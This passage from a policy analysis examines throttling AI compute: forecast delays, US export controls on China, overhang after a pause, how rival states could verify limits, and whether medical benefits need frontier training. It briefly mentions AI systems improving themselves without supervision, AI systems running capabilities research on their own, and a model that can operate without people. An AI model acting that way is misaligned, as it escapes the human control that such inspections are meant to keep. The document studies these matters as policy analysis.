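Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model forecasts that an AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, four years later than if the old compute trend continued. For an AI that completes them 80 percent of the time, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. Both forecasts start from the trend up to 2025, so faster progress since then would change the dates. OpenAI's projected slowdown is also far milder than a throttle, because compute keeps growing throughout.

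Time horizon is a disputed measure of AI capabilities. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with different statistical models and questions how useful the metric is.

A larger uncertainty is whether compute will remain the main limit on research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it will, which rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms so fast that progress accelerates without more compute. Forethought studies this possibility by simulating AI systems that have automated AI research, holding compute constant and letting the systems' contribution to research grow as software improves. If progress accelerated in this way, a freeze on new chips would slow AI development much less than it does in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

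METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) models AI research as depending on both labour and compute. As AI systems take over research tasks, people concentrate on the tasks that remain, so when AI does 90 percent of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as many people. If labour and compute mattered equally in METR's equation, this would cancel out a tenfold cut in compute, provided enough chips remained to run the AI systems. A near-total throttle might not leave enough, because automated researchers run on the same chips as everything else.

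AI developers expect compute to matter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI development as heading towards recursive self-improvement "given enough compute". Brown told investors that Claude would be able to find more efficient methods entirely by itself, and that these methods would therefore arrive faster and faster. He was promoting Anthropic's shares at the time, so his claim is weak evidence of how soon this might happen.

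The AI Futures Project tested its proposed compute floors with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become superintelligent. In the test, the government introduces the floors for customers and published safety research once AI has automated coding, leaving developers 5 percent of their compute for improving capabilities. The project assumes that the published safety research improves capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so for a developer that had devoted all its compute to capabilities, the floors are equivalent to a 90 percent cut.

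Most of the extra time from the floors comes at relatively low capability levels. The AI Futures Project would prefer most of it to come at higher levels, because more capable AI is more dangerous and could also help more with safety research. Its alternative rule would bar companies from using models less than nine months old in their research. This would allow faster progress early on but slow it more at higher levels, because a nine-month delay matters more when each new model is much better than the last.

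These results depend on uncertain inputs. METR counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and finds that one, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The model is therefore more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how many months of delay each would produce.

### US export controls on China

The closest thing to a real test of compute throttling is the United States' attempt since 2022 to limit China's supply of advanced AI chips. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that China was about four to eight months behind the United States in AI capabilities.

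This gap is small given how little compute some Chinese developers have. MiniMax reported spending $141 million on research compute in a year, and Z.ai reported $216 million. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, roughly 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. Frontier compute is growing fivefold a year, so a shortfall of that size would put the two companies about two years behind. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and neither company is necessarily China's best.

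The gap may be small partly because Chinese companies learn from American ones. They can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. The AI Futures Project attributes much of China's progress to distillation and to algorithms discovered in the United States. Smuggled chips may have helped too.

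Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, though, argues that copying probably favours developers with little compute less than people suppose. Leading companies copy their smaller rivals too, especially when those rivals publish their models, and researchers move between them in both directions. Copying also does not appear to replace most research, because followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

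It is hard to say how much of the gap the export controls caused. China might have lagged anyway for lack of investment or experience, or it might have caught up by now if its companies could have bought any chips they wanted. The case does show that a country can stay within months of the frontier while the United States restricts its chip supply, as long as others keep advancing the frontier.

A throttle on the leaders would also slow followers, since they would have no new models to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, which is longer than the current US lead. It concludes that the United States could gain at most a year or so by acting alone, but that an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. A worldwide throttle may therefore slow China more than the effect of export controls suggests.

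### Progress through inference and post-training

Critics of compute limits argue that developers could improve models without larger training runs. Caputo made this case in January 2025 in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Many rules for frontier AI relied on the size of a training run, including thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in a US executive order that President Trump had just revoked. Leading developers had reportedly been disappointed with their latest large runs of pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a mass of text. They were turning to models that reason at length before answering, which uses more compute at inference. Caputo warned that the rules could lose their effect just as risks from the new methods grew.

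Caputo was partly right. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had historically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation. But Epoch AI predicted in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)* that training compute would return to its growth trend, and OpenAI has since described the GPT-6 Astra run as its largest ever, so large training runs evidently still help.

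Developers can trade training compute for inference compute, and vice versa. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* considers a developer that can maintain a model's performance with less training and more inference. A developer under a cap on training could likewise let its model work longer on each problem. However, every task would need the extra inference, whereas the model is trained only once. If each task took ten times as much inference, the same chips could do only a tenth as many tasks. The developer could use more chips to make up the difference under a cap on training, but not under a throttle on all chips.

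In reinforcement learning, a common kind of post-training, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the approaches that worked. Denain and Wu note that this process consists largely of inference. An auditor who sees a cluster generating answers may therefore find it hard to tell whether they are for customers or for training.

The objection is strongest against a cap on pretraining alone. The MIRI draft partly addresses it with a separate limit on post-training, and Calero's cap on research compute would cover post-training and experiments together. Neither would stop a developer from getting better results from existing models through longer inference.

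### What happens when the throttle ends

A throttle may also cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero explains that chips and algorithms can keep improving while a government limits their use. The resulting gap between what developers could do and what they are allowed to do is called an overhang. When the government lifts the limit, developers can use the stockpiled chips and ideas together, and capabilities then rise faster than they would have without the throttle.

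Suppose a government limits AI development to a tenth of today's compute for two years. If companies continue building data centres and the world's capacity still doubles every nine months, capacity will be about 6.3 times today's level when the limit ends. Lifting the limit could then increase the compute available for development about 63-fold at once. Developers would also have any methods they had found during the throttle but lacked the compute to use.

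Calero doesn't expect capabilities to catch up fully with where they would have been without the limit, but the remaining delay might come at the wrong time. He wants to maximise the time spent in a "critical window", when AI is capable enough for people to study its dangers usefully but not yet dangerous. A six-month pause long before that window would add time when people could do little with it. If AI then passed quickly through the window during the rebound, people would have less time to prepare than if there had been no pause.

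Once a throttle ended, how quickly developers could use additional compute would depend on what the throttle had stopped. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that renting chips takes almost no time, building a data centre takes one to two years and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. A throttle that stopped construction would therefore leave a much smaller stockpile, at greater economic cost. If construction continued, some developers might not even need to rent chips. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, while their AI laboratories use perhaps 15 percent of it, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Both companies could move chips from other uses to AI development immediately.

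Calero would avoid a sudden release by letting limits on research compute rise slowly and keeping them in place throughout the critical window. After the first two years in the example above, a government could let the allowance grow fivefold a year, about as fast as frontier training compute grew before the throttle. The allowance would take about six more years to catch up with the growing stock of chips. AI progress might also slow by itself before then, for example because better algorithms became harder to find, which would remove some of the overhang.

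Gradually lifting the limit requires governments to keep enforcing it for years after the emergency that justified it. Over that time, better chips and algorithms make the forbidden capabilities cheaper to reach, so more companies and countries can reach them. As the overhang grows, those that obey the limit also have more to gain from breaking it, because whoever does so first would make a larger jump in capability.

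## Could rival states enforce a throttle on each other?

A throttle would gain the United States more than about a year only if China took part, and each country would want proof that the other was resisting the growing temptation to cheat. They would have to count existing chips, track new ones, check how declared chips are used, find undeclared sites, and respond to a breach in time to make a difference.

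### Counting old chips and tracking new ones

Countries that joined an agreement would declare the chips they already had, and the others would check these declarations against outside evidence, some of which already exists. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips it counted worldwide to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

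A million chips is only about 5 percent of the total, but it would fill more than 60,000 clusters of 16 chips, the size above which the MIRI draft requires registration. Governments could probably narrow the gap, because they can demand records that a nonprofit can't. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes making the leading chip producers hand over detailed production and sales records, which inspectors would compare with the compute each country declares. Smuggled chips are harder to count because, as MIRI researcher Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, they often leave no formal records. Barnett also warns that countries expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it starts.

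New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Besides TSMC and ASML, an advanced AI chip depends on one of three producers of high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Under the regime Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would follow every chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Any factory they couldn't track would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough today, since nobody can build a factory for frontier chips in secret. If better algorithms eventually made simpler chips dangerous, secret factories would become more feasible, but they would still be easier to find than the small data centres that used their chips.

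### Checking what declared chips are doing

The easiest throttle to verify is one that turns chips off. Inspectors can confirm that a machine has no power without learning anything about the software it ran. Koopmanschap and Barten consider controlling declared chips technically solvable even in the worst case, because the operator of a monitored site could cut the power to all its chips from one point. But cutting the power would also end every service those chips provide.

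To keep the services, countries would need to verify that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones, and the tools for this are much less mature. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking whether countries obey limits on AI research. Scher, who also led the work on the MIRI draft, judges that governments could easily set up whistleblower channels, interviews, ordinary intelligence gathering and signed statements from employees. Checking how chips are used would first need significant research and development. For example, software can classify a chip's work by its power draw and memory use, but it distinguishes training from inference more reliably than it distinguishes forbidden research from permitted research.

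Experts disagree widely about how soon hardware could do the checking. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility" for a system that rival states could rely on. A simpler option is to fit existing machines with tamper-detecting meters that record how much energy the chips use and how much data they exchange. These would reveal little about the computation itself, which protects secrets but also limits what inspectors can learn. The Board also suggests that rivals jointly build and guard neutral data centres for the most sensitive work.

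How hard a throttle is to verify depends heavily on its type. If two countries agreed to switch off nine in ten chips, inspectors could check compliance mostly by counting. Checking compliance with the AI Futures Project's floors for customer service and safety research would require them to understand what each company was doing with its compute.

A ban on research into better algorithms is even harder to verify. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, a secret project would eventually want to test its ideas on a large cluster. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods by reviewing the code of training runs on the large monitored clusters.

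Verification could also focus on people. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development. He guesses that if governments made frontier research a crime, effort on it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, though he calls this figure speculative. The estimate also depends on people still doing the research. Once AI systems can do most of it, a secret project would need chips but hardly any staff who might talk.

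### Finding undeclared sites

Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, as do Koopmanschap and Barten. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. In one study, a program that searched satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because there are at most about 1,300 known data centres above 10 megawatts but at least 10,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

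The 10,000-chip figure is based on that single study of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But it also applies only if nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government might hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

At 15 to 35 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take about three to eight days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit for a single training run. They would need roughly five to eleven years to repeat the Grok 4 run, and 100,000 H100s would need roughly five to thirteen months. Satellites could therefore help enforce a throttle meant to stop runs larger than today's, but they would do little to enforce a cap as low as MIRI's.

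Developers may also learn to spread one large training run over many small sites, known as distributed training. Frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on it. If it worked well enough, a project could use a lot of compute without any single site attracting attention. Barnett suggests several responses, including limiting the memory of unregistered clusters and having internet providers look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. Governments could also require smaller clusters to register, but this would bring inspectors into many more buildings.

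People may be better than satellites at revealing small sites. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. For AI, governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Informants in China would probably still face greater risks than those in the United States, so China might get better information about American cheating than the United States would get about Chinese cheating.

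Inspectors need the right to visit a site when they receive a tip about it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. No country has ever demanded such an inspection, so the convention provides a precedent for the rule but no evidence of how well it works.

### How long would there be to respond?

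Koopmanschap and Barten don't say what should happen after inspectors find a violation. Any response has to come before the violator has gained too much. In nuclear agreements, "breakout time" is how long a country would need to reach a forbidden capability after deciding to break the rules. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year from having enough material for a bomb.

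Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how breakout time would change during an AI pause. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader:

follower's progress per month = own research + δ × gap to the leader

Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, which Gan puts at 10.6 percent. At the start, this learning accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stopped, there would be less and less to learn as the gap closed, so the follower, which starts six months behind, would need 12 months to catch up. Gan chose δ to fit the AI Futures Project's estimates of the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time.

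Suppose both countries agree to stop improving their models for 36 months but continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but Gan assumes their compute keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that started later would have more chips and make faster progress. A follower that started cheating on the first day would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. One that started after a year would need 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would need only 5.7. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus any delay in restarting its own programme.

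Whether the follower would cheat depends on what each outcome is worth to it. In Gan's example, the numbers are the same for both countries and combine the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, the value of strategic control and the cost of development:

- If both pause, each gets C = 2.5.
- If one secretly advances and the other doesn't respond, the cheat gets T = 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.
- If both race, each gets R = 1.0.

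Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and get a payoff of 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both held back.

Monitoring can change whether a country chooses to comply or cheat. Let m be the average number of times per month that monitoring would expose an ongoing breach, and w the response window in months. The chance of catching a cheat in time is then 1 − e^(−mw). If the other country catches the cheat in time, it restarts its own programme and both get the racing payoff, R, of 1.0. Let C be the payoff from complying and T the payoff from cheating without being caught in time. Complying is at least as good as cheating when m is at least ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w, so a shorter window requires more monitoring.

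Monitoring also costs money, which Gan sets at η × m for each country, with η = 27. No country will pay more than it gains from cooperating instead of racing, which is C − R. An agreement can therefore hold only if, for both countries:

ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w ≤ (C − R) ÷ η

The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most a country will pay for. With Gan's numbers, the condition becomes 0.383 ÷ w ≤ 0.0556, so the window, w, must be at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. After that, each country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

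| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

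Matched safety research helps because it makes a mutual pause less dangerous, and so more valuable, without making cheating more attractive. Gan's simulations suggest that it would cut the risk of a catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. In the example, this reduction raises C to 2.6 and shortens the necessary window to 5.44 months. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation wouldn't break down at month 31.8, because the pause would by then be so close to its end that the leader would restart before a cheat could catch up, and the model would no longer apply.

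These months are not forecasts, because Gan admits that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also made up. Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage as soon as it passes the paused leader. In the same simulation, a leader that waited out the whole pause would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the decisive advantage came from reaching that point first, the follower would gain much less by secretly advancing. The result also depends on the leader's opportunities to cheat. Gan fixes the follower's response window at 12 months, but if it also shrank as compute grew, the agreement might hold only until month 12.4.

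The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. Gan replaces the example's risks with those of a simulated race that ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At first, the leader would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so its threat to restart doesn't deter anyone. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race ends in catastrophe only 28 percent of the time, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

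Deterrence in this model also falls well short of safety. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still have a 68 percent chance of getting away with it. Monitoring deters cheating only because a country would lose so much if caught. To reduce that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring, which would cost each of them more than three times what it gains from cooperating. A government that feared an irrational or overconfident rival would have reason to demand the extra monitoring.

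The direction of Gan's result is more dependable than the dates, and it favours a throttle over a pause that leaves chip production alone. The window shrinks because a country that might cheat has more chips every month. It would stop shrinking if an agreement also froze the number of working chips, including any that a country might use in secret. Otherwise, the agreement would have to quickly bring down the cost of monitoring or end early. The AI Futures Project's own plan for the United States and China includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, about three times as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's main example.

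### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Monitoring might become cheaper if inspectors watched the developers as well as their chips. Choussat and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, call this "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies, where they could enter the buildings and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of compute use. They could question staff but not operate anything. Most AI companies already record much of this information, and inspectors could use AI systems to search it for possible violations.

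Such inspectors could enforce rules that chip meters can't. To prevent recursive self-improvement, they could examine the jobs that use the most compute and check whether AI systems are running capabilities research on their own. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or which skills companies train into existing models. Choussat and Khoja conclude that a slowdown needs no new technology, only political will. This is plausible for known companies, but inspectors in a company's offices can't see a site that the government has hidden. To find hidden sites, Choussat and Khoja rely on chip records, satellite images and electricity data, which have the weaknesses described above.

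The main drawback is that inspectors from a rival country would see the methods that give a company its lead. Choussat and Khoja reply that rivals can already get most of these secrets, because employees change jobs, publish research and share discoveries widely inside their companies, and because AI developers are vulnerable to spies and hackers. But these secrets only might leak now, whereas inspections would require a company to show them to a rival every day.

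Secrets lost through inspections could also weaken the agreement. The follower in Gan's model catches up mostly by learning from the leader, and halving how fast it learns would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Inspectors who took useful methods home would shorten that time, so inspections would make cheating easier to detect but leave less time to respond to it. Gan's monitoring cost doesn't include this loss of security.

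Companies could reveal less if an AI system reviewed their code and reported only possible violations to inspectors. Scher considers automated review one of the best ways to monitor declared organisations. But inspectors would have to be sure that the review covered all the relevant code and that nobody had tricked the AI system. Scher also warns that governments could misuse close monitoring of researchers for political repression or to suppress legitimate work.

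American companies already plan a voluntary version. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators offices, badges, laptops and "employee-like access", and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution objected that companies would control such audits until they settle and publish their commitments. The audits would also be far easier to accept than inspectors sent by a rival government, but they could show how much an outsider can learn from inside a laboratory.

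### Would the United States and China agree?

The US and China are talking about AI, but not about a throttle. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that they would hold the first meeting by November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include exchanging methods for testing advanced models and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that Americans should have no illusions about the differences between the two countries. President Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve the US lead.

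A throttle would require far more than this. Amodei has ranked possible agreements from most to least feasible: a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; shared testing before release; a speed limit on recursive self-improvement; and a substantial limit on the overall pace of AI development. Sandra Wachter, of the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Associated Press that the coordination needed for a slowdown was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

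Advocates answer that rivals don't need to trust each other to accept inspections. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, let each other's inspectors into military bases to count nuclear weapons. Barnett concedes that today's leaders are unlikely to accept anything similar for AI, but thinks they might if they came to see it as the only way to avoid a catastrophe. Choussat and Khoja add that mass unemployment, terrorism or an AI system out of control would hurt both rivals, whichever had built the AI. But the comparison with START is imperfect. Unlike missiles, which belonged to governments and had no civilian use, AI chips mostly belong to companies that earn money from them. Inspectors could also count missiles without learning how to build better ones, which may not be true of AI inspections.

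Military data centres may be the hardest sites to open to inspectors. Either government could insist on an exemption, which Buterin's weekly signatures were meant to prevent. Even a government that obeyed the agreement would struggle to prove that its closed sites held no forbidden project. Barnett suggests using satellite images, studies of the power supply and chip sales records to check that chips haven't gone to unmonitored sites. These checks could limit the size of an exemption, but not show what the exempt chips were doing. The two countries could instead allow each military a fixed number of chips and set the other limits on the assumption that it would use them all for forbidden work.

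The United States and its allies can put pressure on TSMC and ASML, but they can't make a Chinese manufacturer such as SMIC report its output. Tracking Chinese chips would require China's consent and inspectors in its factories. The quantities are fairly small for now, since Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million chips to China, including those made elsewhere, or about 6 percent of its world total. Chip factories are also too large and complex to hide easily. But in Gan's model, a follower that relies more on its own research and less on learning from the leader catches up sooner. When learning from the leader provides 41 percent of the follower's initial progress instead of 81 percent, the last point at which the agreement can hold moves from month 18.9 to month 2.5. If domestic chips let China do more of its own research, an agreement would become harder to maintain the longer the two countries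 waited to make it.

### What governments could not undo

Barnett examines 15 developments that could end governments' ability to restrain AI and judges how easily they could reverse each one.

| Barnett's judgement | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new methods, including getting more from inference; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing such a model; releasing a model that can operate without people |
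| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; distributed training; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes, such as a US–China war |
| Reversible | Defeated chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; countries' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

These are one researcher's judgements, not measurements, and MIRI favours a halt. Still, most of the reversible developments are political. A government can later accept inspections it once refused, but it can't make people forget a better algorithm.

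A dangerous model is hard to eliminate because it is easy to copy. The largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers make many copies during training, and nobody has found a way to prove to another country that every copy is gone. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may also run on only a few. Once such a model had spread, a throttle would have to reach clusters far smaller than those satellites can find. Barnett therefore agrees with the MIRI draft that limits should come before anyone trains a dangerous model.

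Barnett's recommendations would let AI development continue for now. Governments would look for chip stockpiles, enforce export controls more strictly and fund research into chip monitoring. They would also limit direct chip sales to small buyers, who could rent compute from large data centres instead. The United States and China could begin to build trust by telling each other where their main AI data centres are.

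New chips would also need a tamper-resistant device that proves their location and stops them from working if someone disables it. Manufacturers could build this into the next generation of chips. Until they do, every shipment adds more chips that governments would have to find by other means or refit.

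## Do the medical and other benefits developers promise depend on larger training runs?

Even if a government could order a throttle and check that its rivals complied, AI developers would still object that less compute means fewer cures. Their argument is good for benefits that need a general model far better than today's. But many of the benefits they promise depend on small specialised models, clinical trials, or getting existing treatments to the people who need them.

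### The case for more compute

Amodei, who trained as a biologist, has made the case in most detail. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. A developer could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei guessed that such a model would speed up major biological discoveries at least tenfold, so that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The results might include reliable treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, at least 95 percent fewer cancer cases and deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He warned that he had no rigorous method and could easily be wrong.

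In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help end all disease, perhaps within a decade or so.

"Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer," Altman (2025) wrote in a September blog post, *Abundant Intelligence*. He wrote that the same ten gigawatts might instead provide a personal tutor for every student on earth, and argued that the world should build enough compute to avoid having to choose. Ten gigawatts would run about 16 million H100-equivalents at the ratio of computing capacity to power that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, which is more than nine times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

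Put together, the developers' argument runs as follows:

1. AI could bring enormous benefits, above all in medicine.
2. These benefits need models more capable than today's.
3. More capable models need more compute.
4. A limit on compute would therefore delay the benefits, and people would die who could have lived.

Amodei relies partly on this argument to reject a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

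Amodei already accepts that some benefits may arrive later. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and Anthropic has put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. His disagreement with advocates of a throttle is therefore partly about how much later the benefits should arrive.

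Developers also have money at stake. The day before Altman published his post, Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Altman's cancer example used the same ten-gigawatt figure. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key" to OpenAI's revenue growth* reports that he also saw more compute as the way to raise revenue. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei himself warned in 2024 that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits.

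Developers' financial interest is a good reason to check their claims, but a company can profit from a cure and still be right that it needs compute to find one. It also isn't obvious which policy is most profitable. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay and called for a slower industry, though the rise may have had other causes.

### What each benefit is waiting for

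More compute would help with some of these benefits much more than others.

| Benefit | What mainly holds it back | Effect of a limit on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, coding, help with paperwork | Chips to run existing models, and people's willingness to use them | Small |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins, designing drug molecules | Laboratory data and specialised models | Small, unless the limit is very low |
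| Proving that a drug for a slow disease works | The size, length and cost of clinical trials | Small |
| Bringing existing treatments to poor countries | Money, logistics and weak health systems | Small |
| New research methods and explanations of disease | Ideas, perhaps from a much better general model | Potentially large |

Altman's tutoring example belongs in the first row. Existing models can already explain school mathematics in many languages, so providing a tutor for every student mostly requires chips to run them. A cap on the size of training runs would not restrict those chips, and the AI Futures Project's floor on compute for serving customers would increase their supply. A throttle on all chips, however, would directly reduce this benefit.

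Inventing a treatment doesn't get it to everyone who needs it. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis with drugs for decades, yet it still kills about 1.2 million people a year. Amodei acknowledges that many existing treatments haven't reached everyone, and guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of powerful AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, but only with a huge effort from charities and governments. AI could help plan vaccination campaigns and deliveries, but clinics would still need funding, however large the training run.

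### Specialised models need far less compute

AlphaFold, the best-known success of AI in biology, was a specialised model. DeepMind trained its second version for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips, using roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

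Newer biology models are larger, but still small compared with frontier language models. The table compares four of them with the compute cap in the MIRI draft treaty, the strictest under discussion. The AlphaFold figures are estimates based on the chips and training time used.

| Model | What it does | Training compute, in FLOP | Status under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Predicts the shapes of proteins | About 3 × 10²¹ | No report or approval |
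| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Predicts how proteins bind to drugs, DNA and other molecules | About 4 × 10²² | Advance report and approval |
| ESM3 (2024) | Generates new proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Illegal without an exception |
| Evo 2 (2025) | Analyses and generates DNA sequences | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Illegal without an exception |

The MIRI draft would affect leading biology models. ESM3 is just over the draft's limit, and Evo 2 is at about twice the limit. Research groups could apply for exceptions, but the United States and China would have to keep granting them.

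The milder proposals would all leave developers far more compute than such models need. Under the AI Futures Project's floors, OpenAI would keep about 85,000 H100-equivalents for improving models, which could repeat Evo 2's training in one to two days at 15 to 35 percent of peak speed. Experiments would require more compute, but even ten times as much as the training run used would take less than three weeks.

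Governments may have other reasons to restrict biology models, because a model that can design a useful protein might also help someone design a dangerous one. The US executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025 set a separate, much lower reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Both biology models in the last two rows would have exceeded it. The order required companies to report such models but did not require them to stop training.

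A throttle on hardware is much less selective than a cap. Withholding the weekly signatures Buterin proposes would stop a university's protein model along with a frontier language model in the same data centre. To spare the university's work, something would have to replace the compute taken away.

### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

A specialised model can suggest a molecule in hours, but companies still have to find out whether it works in people. They usually test a drug for safety in a small group (Phase 1), look for signs of an effect in more patients (Phase 2), and then confirm the effect in large trials (Phase 3). Several drugs found with the help of AI have gone through at least the first two phases.

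| Drug and company | Disease | Trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs | Phase 2a, 71 patients, 12 weeks | Lung capacity rose by 98 ml on 60 mg once a day and fell by 20 ml on placebo |
| Zasocitinib, Takeda | Psoriasis | Phase 2b, 259 patients, 12 weeks | Symptoms fell by at least 75 percent in 67 percent of patients on the highest dose and 6 percent on placebo |
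| REC-994, Recursion | Cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease of blood vessels in the brain | Phase 2, 62 patients | Safe, but with no lasting benefit; Recursion dropped it in 2025 |
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Eczema | Phase 2a, 91 patients | Safe, but did not reduce itching or inflammation |

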